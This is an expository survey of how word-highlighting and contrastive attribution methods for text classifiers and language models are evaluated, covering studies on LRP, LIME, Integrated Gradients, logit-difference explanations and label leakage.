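On Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network, LRP and Grad-CAM-Text start from the same amount for each filter. Plain LRP equals gradient times input here, so that amount is Eₖₜ before Grad-CAM-Text sets negative gradients to zero. LRP then divides the amount among the words of the filter's phrase, in positive and negative shares, while Grad-CAM-Text gives all of it to every word. The gap between 0.26 and 0.65 on the reviews must therefore come from how the methods assign these amounts to words, or from dropping the negative amounts, not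 from a better measurement of what each filter did for the class.

The two tests also accept different words. In a hybrid document, any word from the right passage is a hit, including "it" or a full stop, whereas a reader needs a word that people associate with the class. In an example from Poerner and colleagues, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network probably learns it as a sign of electronics. LRP marked the name as evidence, but the person who annotated the same post by hand did not. If the network uses the name, LRP's report is accurate, but a reader who saw only "Kolstad" could not guess the topic.

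LIME may also have had an advantage because of the quantity it explained. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe it as finding words whose absence greatly reduces the predicted class's probability, while LRP started from the output before softmax. Their wording suggests that the two methods explained different quantities. With two classes, a word can raise the probability of "negative" by lowering the positive logit, and an explanation of the negative logit would miss this.

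The hybrid documents support this for two classes. For the Yelp convolutional network, the score for gradient times input rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when it explained the probability instead of the logit. On 20 newsgroups, it fell from 0.89 to 0.81. So the choice of output could account for part of LIME's lead on the reviews, but there is less reason to expect it to matter on the abstracts. It cannot account for all of the lead in either case, because Grad-CAM-Text also explains a logit.

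### Whether word deletion predicts what people guess

Deleting highlighted words and measuring the effect on the prediction is much cheaper than recruiting readers. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, checked whether the two kinds of test agree. The classifiers were simple neural networks that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. For each dataset, more than 400 workers saw the full text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

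The automatic measure in the table is the average drop in the predicted class's probability as the tester deletes the ten highest-ranked words one by one.

| | Films, fall in probability | Films, correct guesses | Newsgroups, fall in probability | Newsgroups, correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
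| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

In both tests, random words come last by a wide margin and LIME improves with more samples. The three best methods differ only slightly, and people's ranking of them changes between the two datasets, so word deletion is useful for rejecting a bad method but not for choosing between good ones.

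For individual explanations, the agreement is weaker. On the film reviews, the rank correlation between the fall in probability and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the kind of prediction, and was higher when the classifier was wrong. For posts that the classifier correctly assigned to one of the two newsgroup classes, the correlation was −0.16, so workers did slightly worse when the highlighted words mattered more to the prediction.

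Accidental cues explain some of these failures. In one film review, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which the classifier had learned to associate with praise because of the films in its training data. Most workers guessed wrong. In an email from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "proofs", all of which occur more often in the Christianity group. The classifier confidently predicted Christianity, but workers guessed atheism. The explanation failed the guessing test even though it did well on the deletion test, since deleting a small share of the words would have changed the prediction. Nguyen suggests that showing how often each word occurs in the two classes, or adding counter-evidence such as "atheists", would have helped.

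González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that Nguyen's workers could rely on their own beliefs, because the classifier mostly behaved as a person would and they had no training phase to learn how it behaved. They think workers probably relied on those beliefs exclusively, but Nguyen's breakdown suggests this is too strong. With random highlights, workers matched only 48% of the correct "negative" predictions on film reviews, so they cannot have answered mainly by reading the reviews. When the classifier had wrongly predicted "negative", correct guesses of its prediction rose from 36% with ten random words to 78% with the ten words whose deletion mattered most.

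González and colleagues show in their own experiment that the concern still matters. People had to predict which answer a model would pick out of a passage, with the ten most important words highlighted. One model was good at the task. The other followed an absurd rule and chose the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. People predicted 84% of the good model's answers with highlights from Integrated Gradients and 79% with highlights from plain gradients. For the absurd model, they predicted 58% with Integrated Gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Without highlights, they predicted 45% of the good model's answers and 16% of the absurd model's. A test that uses only accurate classifiers can therefore favour a method whose highlights match what people already expect.

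### Training an explanation to be guessable

If a correct guess is the measure of success, a developer can train an explanation method to produce correct guesses. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a message from an explainer to a layperson, either a human or a simple classifier, who must recover the original classifier's prediction from a few unordered words. They compared existing methods this way, and also trained an explainer and a machine layperson together to make the guesses correct. To discourage the pair from learning a trivial code, they barred common function words from the messages and gradually increased how often the explainer could see the prediction, up to 20% of the time.

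On film reviews, people recovered 96.75% of predictions from the trained explainer's messages, which averaged 2.7 words. They recovered 89.25% from the five words with the most attention and 73.5% from the five words with the highest gradient-times-input scores.

The trained explainer failed with people on a harder task, in which the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The machine layperson recovered 93.5% of the predictions, but people recovered only 58%, fewer than with any other method tested. Training had evidently given the highlighted words a meaning for the explainer and the machine layperson that people did not share. A high score with a machine reader therefore does not show that people can understand the explanation.

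A machine reader can also score highly when it is given randomly chosen words instead of an explanation. On news articles in four topics, it recovered 92.4% of predictions from ten random words and 97.6% from the ten words with the most attention. On film reviews, it recovered 67.3% from random words. Most words in the news articles hint at the class, as they do in the arXiv abstracts, so results on such data are hard to interpret without a random baseline.

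### Class-guessing on transformers

A similar test on BERT, a transformer language model, did not reproduce Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's ranking. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed workers the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-ranked words of a text in their original positions, with dots in place of the other words. Five workers judged each case, and the most common answer counted. The table gives the percentage of 100 correctly classified texts whose class workers identified from five words, and an overall score that combines all five lengths and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

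| | Film reviews, 5 words | Film reviews, overall | News topics, 5 words | News topics, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 76.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 68.1 |
| Random words | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 62.9 |

LIME went from first place to below random words, perhaps partly because of its settings. Lu and colleagues used the default settings of Captum, a library of attribution methods. According to Captum's documentation, Kernel SHAP, a close relative of LIME, uses 50 samples by default and treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the user groups them. BERT represents each word or word-piece by 768 numbers, so a text of 256 pieces would have nearly 200,000 features, too many for 50 samples to rank. It is a guess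 that LIME ran this way in the study, but Nguyen's results confirm that the number of samples matters. In an earlier study that Lu and colleagues cite, LIME came first in deletion tests on BERT. They take the contrast as evidence that automatic tests disagree with people, but the two studies may have used very different versions of LIME.

Attention scores highlight the same words for every class, just as attention rollout highlights the same parts of an image. Yet workers correctly identified the class of 66% of film reviews and 73% of news articles from the five words with the most attention. The class-guessing test can therefore give a high score to an explanation with no class sensitivity, provided that the document is typical of its class and the classifier is right.

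Misclassified texts should expose such a method, as they did with LRP. Lu and colleagues tested 100 of them per dataset, but scored the workers' answers against the true label, not the classifier's prediction. With five words from Integrated Gradients, workers identified the true topic of 50 misclassified news articles, compared with 15 for random words. They count this as a success, but it would be a failure for someone who wants to know why the classifier chose the wrong topic, because the highlighted words suggested the topic that the classifier rejected.

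Showing more words can make the class harder to identify. In 28 of the 100 film reviews, workers identified the class from a short list of Integrated Gradients words but failed with a longer one. A single extra word such as "well" can reverse the impression a review gives. Lu and colleagues contrast this with pictures, where someone who recognises a cat from a few pixels will rarely stop recognising it when more appear. The result of a test that always shows three or five words is therefore specific to that length.

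More recent comparisons do not settle which method is best. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), Integrated Gradients consistently marked words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" in a sentiment task, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' results for that method. Attention rollout often marked punctuation and a special token that has no meaning of its own. But *DMDIntel* (2026) found Integrated Gradients the weakest at ranking the expected words near the top in its printed examples. That paper introduces a competing method and tests it on two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the examples printed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the paper's favoured method, Grad-ELLM, picks out "engrossing" and "never boring" more consistently than attention and gradient methods do. *Contrast-CAT*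 (2025), which compares a model's internal activity on a text with its activity on texts from other classes, highlights "fails" and "disappointment" in negative reviews.

Examples like these rely on the same associations as the guessing test but lack its safeguard of hiding the rest of the text or the predicted class. They are weak evidence of what the models used. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of accidental cues in text classification, includes a film review with the rating "4/10". The top-ranked token is "10" in one set of results and "vampire" in another. Neither would help a reader guess that the reviewer disliked the film, but a classifier could well have learned to use either.

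*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies a design close to hybrid documents to language models that answer questions from supplied passages. The model receives two passages, only one of which contains the answer. The test compares how highly an explanation ranks the first passage's words when that passage contains the answer with how highly it ranks them when the second passage does. A method that always favours the first passage gains no advantage, because its preference cancels out. The original hybrid documents had no control for such a preference. The framework also measures how well the top highlights predict which source the model relied on.

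## Explaining why a text model chose one answer over another

Highlighted words can let a reader guess the predicted class, or come from the right passage of a hybrid document, without showing why the model chose that class over a particular alternative. Explaining the difference between the two outputs addresses this more directly, as it does with images. A text classifier usually has only a handful of classes to compare, but a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands, so the explanation depends even more on which alternative the chosen token is compared with.

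### Keeping only what separates two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, make the comparison inside the classifier. The classifier first turns a text into a list of numbers h, its hidden representation. Each class has a list of weights w, and its logit is the dot product w · h. Let u be the target's weights minus the rival's. The logit difference is then u · h, and any part of h perpendicular to u adds the same amount to both logits. Projecting h onto u discards those parts:

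projection of h = [(u · h) / (u · u)] × u

Suppose a classifier's hidden representation has two numbers, with weights (2, 1) for "dentist" and (1, 0) for "surgeon". A biography with h = (3, −1) gets logits of 5 and 3. The direction u, the difference between the two weight vectors, is (1, 1). The projection of h onto u is also (1, 1), which gives logits of 3 and 1. The discarded part, (2, −2), had added 2 to each logit, so removing it doesn't change the difference between them.

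To measure how much a feature contributes, the researchers remove it and compare the target's relative probability (its share of the two classes' combined probability) before and after:

change = pₜ / (pₜ + pᵣ) − qₜ / (qₜ + qᵣ)

where p stands for the probabilities before the removal and q for those after it. The table continues the invented example by removing one word at a time.

| | h | Dentist's logit | Surgeon's logit | Difference | Dentist's relative probability |
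|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | (3, −1) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Without "oral" | (2.5, −2) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Without "medical" | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

Removing either "oral" or "medical" lowers the dentist's logit by 2, so an explanation of that logit would rank the two words equally. Removing "oral" changes the relative probability by 0.26, but removing "medical" does not change it, because "medical" supports both professions.

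The projection does not affect these changes, as Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge, because relative probability depends only on u · h, which the projection preserves. The contrast therefore comes from comparing the two probabilities, and someone who only wants this measure can skip the projection.

Relative probability also has the drawback that Good saw in measuring evidence by changes in probability. Removing a feature worth 3 logits always divides the odds by about 20, but the change in relative probability depends on the target's initial lead. The change is 0.61 if the lead falls from 2 to −1 logits, but less than 0.001 if it falls from 10 to 7.

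### Which rival a feature counts against

Jacovi and colleagues first tested a RoBERTa-large model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Models for this task often rely on shortcuts, such as word overlap (every content word of the second sentence also appears in the first) or a negation like "no" in the second sentence.

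The researchers removed overlap from the hidden representation by repeatedly deleting the directions a linear classifier could use to detect it. For negation, they rewrote sentences by hand, adding a negation without changing the meaning.

| Feature | Predicted class | Rival | Change in relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Entailment | Neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.006 |
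| Negation | Contradiction | Entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation | Contradiction | Neutral | 0.051 |

An explanation of the entailment class alone would show that overlap mattered, but not that it mattered almost entirely for choosing entailment over "neutral". Consistent with this, the model labelled only 6% of sentence pairs with complete overlap as neutral, but 29% as contradictions.

A second model sorted biographies into 27 professions. Removing gender from its hidden representation had the largest effect on "paralegal" against "attorney", changing the relative probability by 0.804, compared with 0.084 for "nurse" against "physician". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men.

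Masking only names and pronouns produced a much smaller change, 0.105, for "paralegal" against "attorney". Other words in a biography can also indicate gender, which may explain part of the gap. But deleting every direction that helps detect gender may also remove other information about the profession, so the larger figure could overstate gender's effect.

Masking names and pronouns barely changed the probability of "paralegal" relative to "composer" (0.0002). Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the model uses demographic cues to separate professions that are otherwise similar. The measure may exaggerate this pattern. When the model labels a biography "paralegal", it probably gives "composer" almost no probability, so the relative probability stays close to 1 even if the odds change considerably.

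### When contrastive and ordinary highlights look alike

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested whether contrastive attributions differ from ordinary ones and whether they more closely match the words people choose. They trained small, base and large versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 as classifiers. For each prediction, they attributed both the target's logit and the difference between that logit and a rival's, using LRP, gradient times input and the size of the gradient.

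On two sentiment datasets, the LRP attributions for the two quantities had a correlation above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Training encourages this, because each step of plain gradient descent changes the two classes' final weights by equal and opposite amounts. If the two logits become equal and opposite, their difference is twice the target's logit. But this is not guaranteed, since explaining the probability instead of the logit did help on the two-class Yelp reviews.

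The other two datasets had more classes. One contained biographies of people in five medical professions (psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician), and the other contained Wikipedia abstracts about eight classes of animal. The table shows the rank correlation between the ordinary and contrastive attributions.

| Model | Biographies: small, base, large | Animals: small, base, large |
|---|---|---|
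| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

People marked the words in 100 biographies that explained each person's profession. One version of the task asked why the person was, for example, a nurse, and the other asked why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people marked each biography in each version. They marked 8 words on average for the plain question and 4 for the contrastive one. For a surgeon, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question.

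The participants' choices agreed about as well between the two versions as within each one. The models' contrastive and ordinary attributions also matched those choices about equally well, with agreement scores that differed by at most 0.06 across all professions. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

The instructions weaken that conclusion. Even for the plain question, they listed all five professions and told people to choose words related to the given profession, not generic ones, so people could have been comparing it with the other four. Also, agreement with their choices measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

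The two attributions can also be highly correlated yet differ in a way that matters to a reader. Suppose a biography has 30 words, and naming a rival class moves the fifteenth-ranked word to first place while the others stay in order. The rank correlation is still 0.95. In one published example about a nurse, the most important word for RoBERTa changed from "worked" to "abortion" when the explanation named a rival class.

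The two attributions were also more alike when the model was confident, so an average over many easy texts is a poor guide to the uncertain ones, where someone is more likely to need an explanation. A small difference can mean only that the target and the rival share little evidence. For example, the word "dental" supports only one of the five professions, and an ordinary explanation already highlights it. Eberle and colleagues point out that datasets with hundreds of closely related labels could give different results.

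T5's correlations may be lower because it writes the label as text, so the logit being explained belongs to one token in a large vocabulary. Much of that logit may reflect evidence that the next token should name a profession, and this evidence supports all five labels.

### One next word has several explanations

A language model's next word has to fit the grammar, the topic and often a singular or plural form. An attribution of that word's logit combines the evidence for all of these. The invented figures below show how much three words in "The vet examined three sick ..." contribute to the logits of four possible next words.

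| | vet | three | sick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| dog | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| chairs | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| barked | 2.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| dogs minus dog (number) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| dogs minus chairs (topic) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| dogs minus barked (grammar) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

An explanation of the "dogs" logit ranks "three" last, although "three" is the only reason for choosing the plural over the singular. "Sick" ranks first because it supports predicting both a noun and an animal, but its score of 2.5 does not show how much comes from each.

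*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example from GPT-2 of an explanation that doesn't separate the chosen word from the alternatives. When the model continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the ordinary explanation attributed the prediction mostly to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. Explaining why the model chose "barking" over "crying" highlighted "dog", and explaining why it chose "barking" over "walking" highlighted "stop".

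They adapted three existing attribution methods to this kind of question. Let d be the target token's logit minus the rival's, and let xᵢ be the embedding of input token i, which is the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Write ∇ᵢd for the gradient of d with respect to xᵢ. The scores for token i are

contrastive gradient norm = sum of the absolute values in ∇ᵢd

contrastive gradient times input = xᵢ · ∇ᵢd

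contrastive erasure = d(full input) − d(input with xᵢ set to zero)

Like an ordinary gradient norm, the contrastive gradient norm has no sign, so swapping the target and the rival leaves every score unchanged. The other two methods give signed scores, equal to the ordinary score for the target minus that for the rival. In the vet's sentence, removing "three" lowers the logit of "dogs" by 1.5 and raises that of "dog" by 1.0, so the contrastive erasure score for "three" is 2.5. Erasure measures the effect directly, but it requires running the model again for every token.

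### Finding the word that decides the grammar

To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences from a collection called BLiMP. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, which makes one grammatical and the other not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice, here "teenagers", and then checked how highly each method ranked it.

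The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2. A sentence scores 1 if a deciding word ranks first, 1/2 if the highest-ranked one is second, and so on. The distance is the average number of tokens between the deciding word and the word the model has to predict.

| Choice | Distance | Random scores | Gradient times input: ordinary, contrastive | Erasure: ordinary, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
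| teenagers ... themselves / herself | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.50, 0.86 | 0.73, 0.95 |
| sketch of lights doesn't / don't | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.43, 0.50 |
| those lucky guys / guy | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.68 |
| Jeffrey hasn't / haven't | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.72, 0.84 |
| this mouse / mice | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.35 |

The contrastive methods did better overall, especially when the deciding word was further from the choice. But they did worse on "this mouse", where the deciding word comes immediately before the choice. Ordinary gradient times input tends to rank the previous word highest whatever the question, so its score of 0.98 there may reflect the word's position more than its grammatical role. Even so, contrastive erasure scored only 0.35, below random scores, so comparing the answer with an alternative does not make every attribution method reliable.

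The rules also identify the word that should determine the grammar, but GPT-2 may have used another cue. Low scores could therefore result from the model's use of that cue as well as from flaws in the explanation.

### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 preferred. The students saw the preceding text, usually with an explanation of the model's choice, and made 4,000 predictions in total. The model chose the correct continuation half the time, so picking the better continuation would not help students predict its choice.

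| Explanation | Correct predictions | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The contrast improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050), which is weak evidence of a small benefit. For erasure, the students' opinion improved by 18 points but their accuracy by only 1.5, so a person's sense that an explanation helped is a poor measure of how much it helped.

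### Grouping thousands of rivals

A vocabulary has too many words for anyone to read a separate explanation for each alternative, but a model may prefer the target word to many of them for the same reason. Yin and Neubig took common target words and compared each one with 10,000 alternatives in 500 sentences, then grouped the alternatives whose explanations highlighted similar evidence.

When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "page", one group consisted mostly of plural nouns. These groups differed from the words with the most similar embeddings, which for "she" included "he", "they" and "we". GPT-2 therefore seems to use similar evidence to reject alternatives that differ from the target in the same grammatical way.

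The groups are imperfect, since the supposedly inanimate rivals to "man" included "fish" and "mouse". Still, a practical way to explain a model's choice of next word may be to show one typical rival from each of the largest groups instead of averaging over the whole vocabulary.

### The logit difference inside a language model

The logit difference is also convenient for studying a model's internal parts. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, whose final value determines the logits. Apart from a final rescaling, each part's direct contribution to the logit difference is therefore its output multiplied by the difference between the target's weights and the rival's. These contributions can be added together, and anything that supports both answers equally cancels out.

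Suppose a model has to continue "Katherine can't help" with "herself" or "himself", and three of its parts contribute the following invented amounts.

| Part of the model | herself | himself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects that a reflexive pronoun should follow | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Passes on the gender associated with the name | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Favours the more common word | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
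| Total | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Someone who measured only the logit of "herself" would conclude that the first part mattered most. Removing it would lower that logit from 6.0 to 2.0, but "herself" would still be 7.4 times as probable as "himself".

Researchers can test the second part by activation patching, which replaces a part's output with the output that same part produces on a slightly different text. In "Robert can't help", the gender part might contribute −1.0 to "herself" and 1.5 to "himself". Copying those values into the run with "Katherine" changes the logit difference from 2.0 to −3.0, so the model prefers "himself". Copying the first part's output changes nothing, because it is the same for both names. In a real model, changing one part also affects later layers, and the measured change includes these indirect effects.

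As with masking tests on images, researchers should report the two probabilities along with the difference, because removing the first part of the text might make both pronouns less probable than "but" or "it".

### Explaining the mistakes of recent models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the logit difference to investigate mistakes, mainly by small Qwen3 models, on standard benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and long agent tasks. The agent tasks' inputs averaged about 12,000 tokens.

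For each mistake, four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals that at least two models agreed on. The rival was the highest-ranked alternative that would have corrected the answer. The wrong token's logit had to exceed the rival's by more than 1, which made the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Tan and colleagues then used AttnLRP, a form of LRP for transformers, to attribute the difference between the two logits.

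In one case, a user asked for a Japan trip itinerary without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but the attribution did not show this effect. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against the comma.

This approach applies only to mistakes that begin at one token and that another token can correct. Only 17% to 21% of mistakes in instruction, programming and agent tasks met all the conditions, compared with 41% in mathematics. The results therefore describe only the minority of mistakes that suit the method.

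In the selected cases, highlighting the input was enough to reveal a pattern in most mistakes outside mathematics. In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. Other cases required tracing the contributions through the layers. One prompt told the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model began again with "First" instead of opening the brackets. The evidence for the brackets grew sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded the evidence for "First", but it fell behind again in the later layers.

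Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. After calculating that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, one model wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The error lay in the calculation, so no word in the prompt could explain it, and the analysis did not examine individual neurons. In another case, most of the preference came from the token that marks the beginning of the text. The heatmaps leave this token out of their colour scale because it often receives a large attribution but carries no content, so they can hide the largest contribution.

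Tan and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted tokens affected the answer. On 60 mistakes, using the form of LRP they chose, they had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens before the model stopped preferring the wrong token, compared with 2.0 for an older form of LRP and 3.7 for gradients. This supports their choice of LRP, but the published comparison doesn't include ordinary attribution of the wrong token's logit, so it doesn't show how much the contrast helped. The model could also have switched to a different wrong token.

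Their comparison of model sizes needs similar caution. When larger models corrected a mistake, the attributions shifted from favouring the wrong token to opposing it, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. But LRP attributions add up to roughly the wrong token's logit minus the correct token's, so their total has to become negative once the model prefers the correct token. The shift in the attributions for the instruction's own words is more informative, because the change in the total could have come from other words.

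### Answers many words long

In a longer answer, every token depends on the prompt and on the tokens the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how attribution divides between the two. It applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation.

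If a model writes a false name in a summary, the preceding words of the summary may receive most of the attribution because they show that a name should follow. This could be misread as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered, and it does not reveal which passage of the source led to the false name. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed and attributed the prediction only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

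The earlier words can be the evidence that separates two answers, so excluding them is not always right. In an example from Yin and Neubig, a model translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French has to choose between the masculine "il" and the feminine "elle" for "it". The contrastive explanation highlights "nouveau vase" in the unfinished translation, where the adjective shows that the noun is masculine.

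The output that researchers choose to explain also matters in language models. Nguyen found a rank correlation of only 0.57 between the prompt tokens' attributions for a token's logit and those for its log-probability. The log-probability already includes a weighted contrast with the rest of the vocabulary. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, because the attributions on this model often did not add up to the change they were supposed to explain.

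Comparing two complete answers, a and b, to a prompt x requires the difference between their log-probabilities:

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = Σ log p(aᵢ | x, earlier tokens of a) − Σ log p(bᵢ | x, earlier tokens of b)

If two answers begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the comparison. "The capital is Lyon" and "The capital is Paris" differ only in the last word, so if each city is a single token, the comparison reduces to one logit difference. If the answers diverge earlier, each later word adds a term that depends on that answer's wording. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, and the model may divide its probability among several ways of saying the same thing. A difference in probability between two answers can therefore reflect their length or style as well as their content.

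Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, avoid these calculations by replacing parts of the prompt, running the language model again and scoring the new response against the original. The score can measure, for example, whether the new response contradicts the original or is less helpful. The method looks for the fewest replacements that push the score past a threshold, and one version limits the number of model runs. The method needs no access to the model's logits or weights.

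In one example, removing "right-wing" from a prompt about right-wing conservatism reversed the model's answer. In this kind of counterfactual explanation, the user chooses how the new response should differ from the original, but not the response itself. The edit may also change the question. A new answer about conservatism in general shows that the wording matters, but not why the model gave its original answer rather than another answer to the same question.

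### Choosing a rival in free text

The runner-up token is convenient to compare against, but it often differs from the chosen token in a way that is irrelevant to the user's question. If a model completes "The vet examined three sick ..." with a plural noun, the runner-up might be another plural, such as "cats". Most of the evidence for a plural noun would then cancel, so the explanation wouldn't help someone who wanted to know why the model used the plural. In longer answers, the runner-up may be a synonym or a different way to start the sentence.

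For a mistake, a better rule is to choose a rival token that would have led the model back towards a correct answer. The result may not depend too much on which suitable token the researcher picks. When Tan and colleagues tried three other rivals for each of 12 mistakes, on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same.

When someone asks only "why?", the implied alternative depends on what that person expected. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer this alternative. Participants read short stories followed by questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the alternative the questioner probably had in mind. Other participants judged what was likely to happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead.

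The chosen alternatives correlated most strongly with what could have happened instead (0.82), and less with similarity (0.62) and what was likely to happen next (0.58). A rule that always picks the most probable or most similar alternative may therefore miss the intended one. The study had only 15 story versions with three options each, so it gives limited guidance for open-ended answers.

Language models varied in how often they agreed with people's most common choice on the same task. Llama-3.1-70B agreed in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two smaller models in 6 and 5. A system that has to guess should therefore name the alternative it rejected in its explanation, for example "Lyon rather than Paris", so that a user who meant something else can correct it.

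## When the highlighted evidence gives away the class but misreports the model

Readers can name the predicted class from the highlighted words and still misjudge the probability the classifier gave it. Suppose a review reads "Lovely screen, hopeless battery". "Lovely screen" raises the logit difference between "positive" and "negative" by 2, and "hopeless battery" lowers it by 2. With no text, the classifier gives both classes the same probability. The whole review therefore has a logit difference of 0, and each class has a probability of 50%.

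A method that explains "positive" by its strongest evidence shows only "lovely screen". On those two words alone, the classifier would give "positive" a probability of 88%, and a reader would probably conclude that the review is clearly positive. An explanation of "negative" would show only "hopeless battery" and make that class look just as certain. Each remark does count for the class it appears under, but the method also reveals the class by leaving out the other remark. This is label leakage, which occurs when the selection of evidence reveals more about the class than the evidence itself supports.

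The three-bird classifier leaks in the same way if an explanation shows only the features with positive weights for the class.

| Class explained | Features shown | Probability from the features shown | Probability from the whole photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue grosbeak | Blue body, wing bars, branch | 88% | 88% |
| Grandala | Blue body, branch | 45% | 10% |
| Goldfinch | Wing bars, branch | 52% | 2% |

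The probabilities from the features shown add up to 185%. The goldfinch looks like the best answer when judged only on the evidence shown for it, although the classifier almost rules it out. Explanations that select evidence this way score well on tests that ask people to guess the class. Readers can recognise the predicted class from LIME's words even when the prediction is wrong, but this does not show whether they knew how much evidence there was against it.

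### Selectors that learn a code

An explanation can also leak the class when the evidence it shows is meaningless. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector picks a few pixels of a picture, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per picture. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the pixel it picked, and the predictor had learned to decode it. This code needs only ten of the 784 positions in each picture, one for each digit.

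To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures with randomly hidden pixels. The positions of the visible pixels then carry no information about the digit, so the evaluator has to use the pixels' values. REAL-X, their own explanation method, trains its predictor the same way. BASE-X uses REAL-X's optimisation but trains the selector and predictor together, as L2X and a similar method, INVASE, do.

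| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

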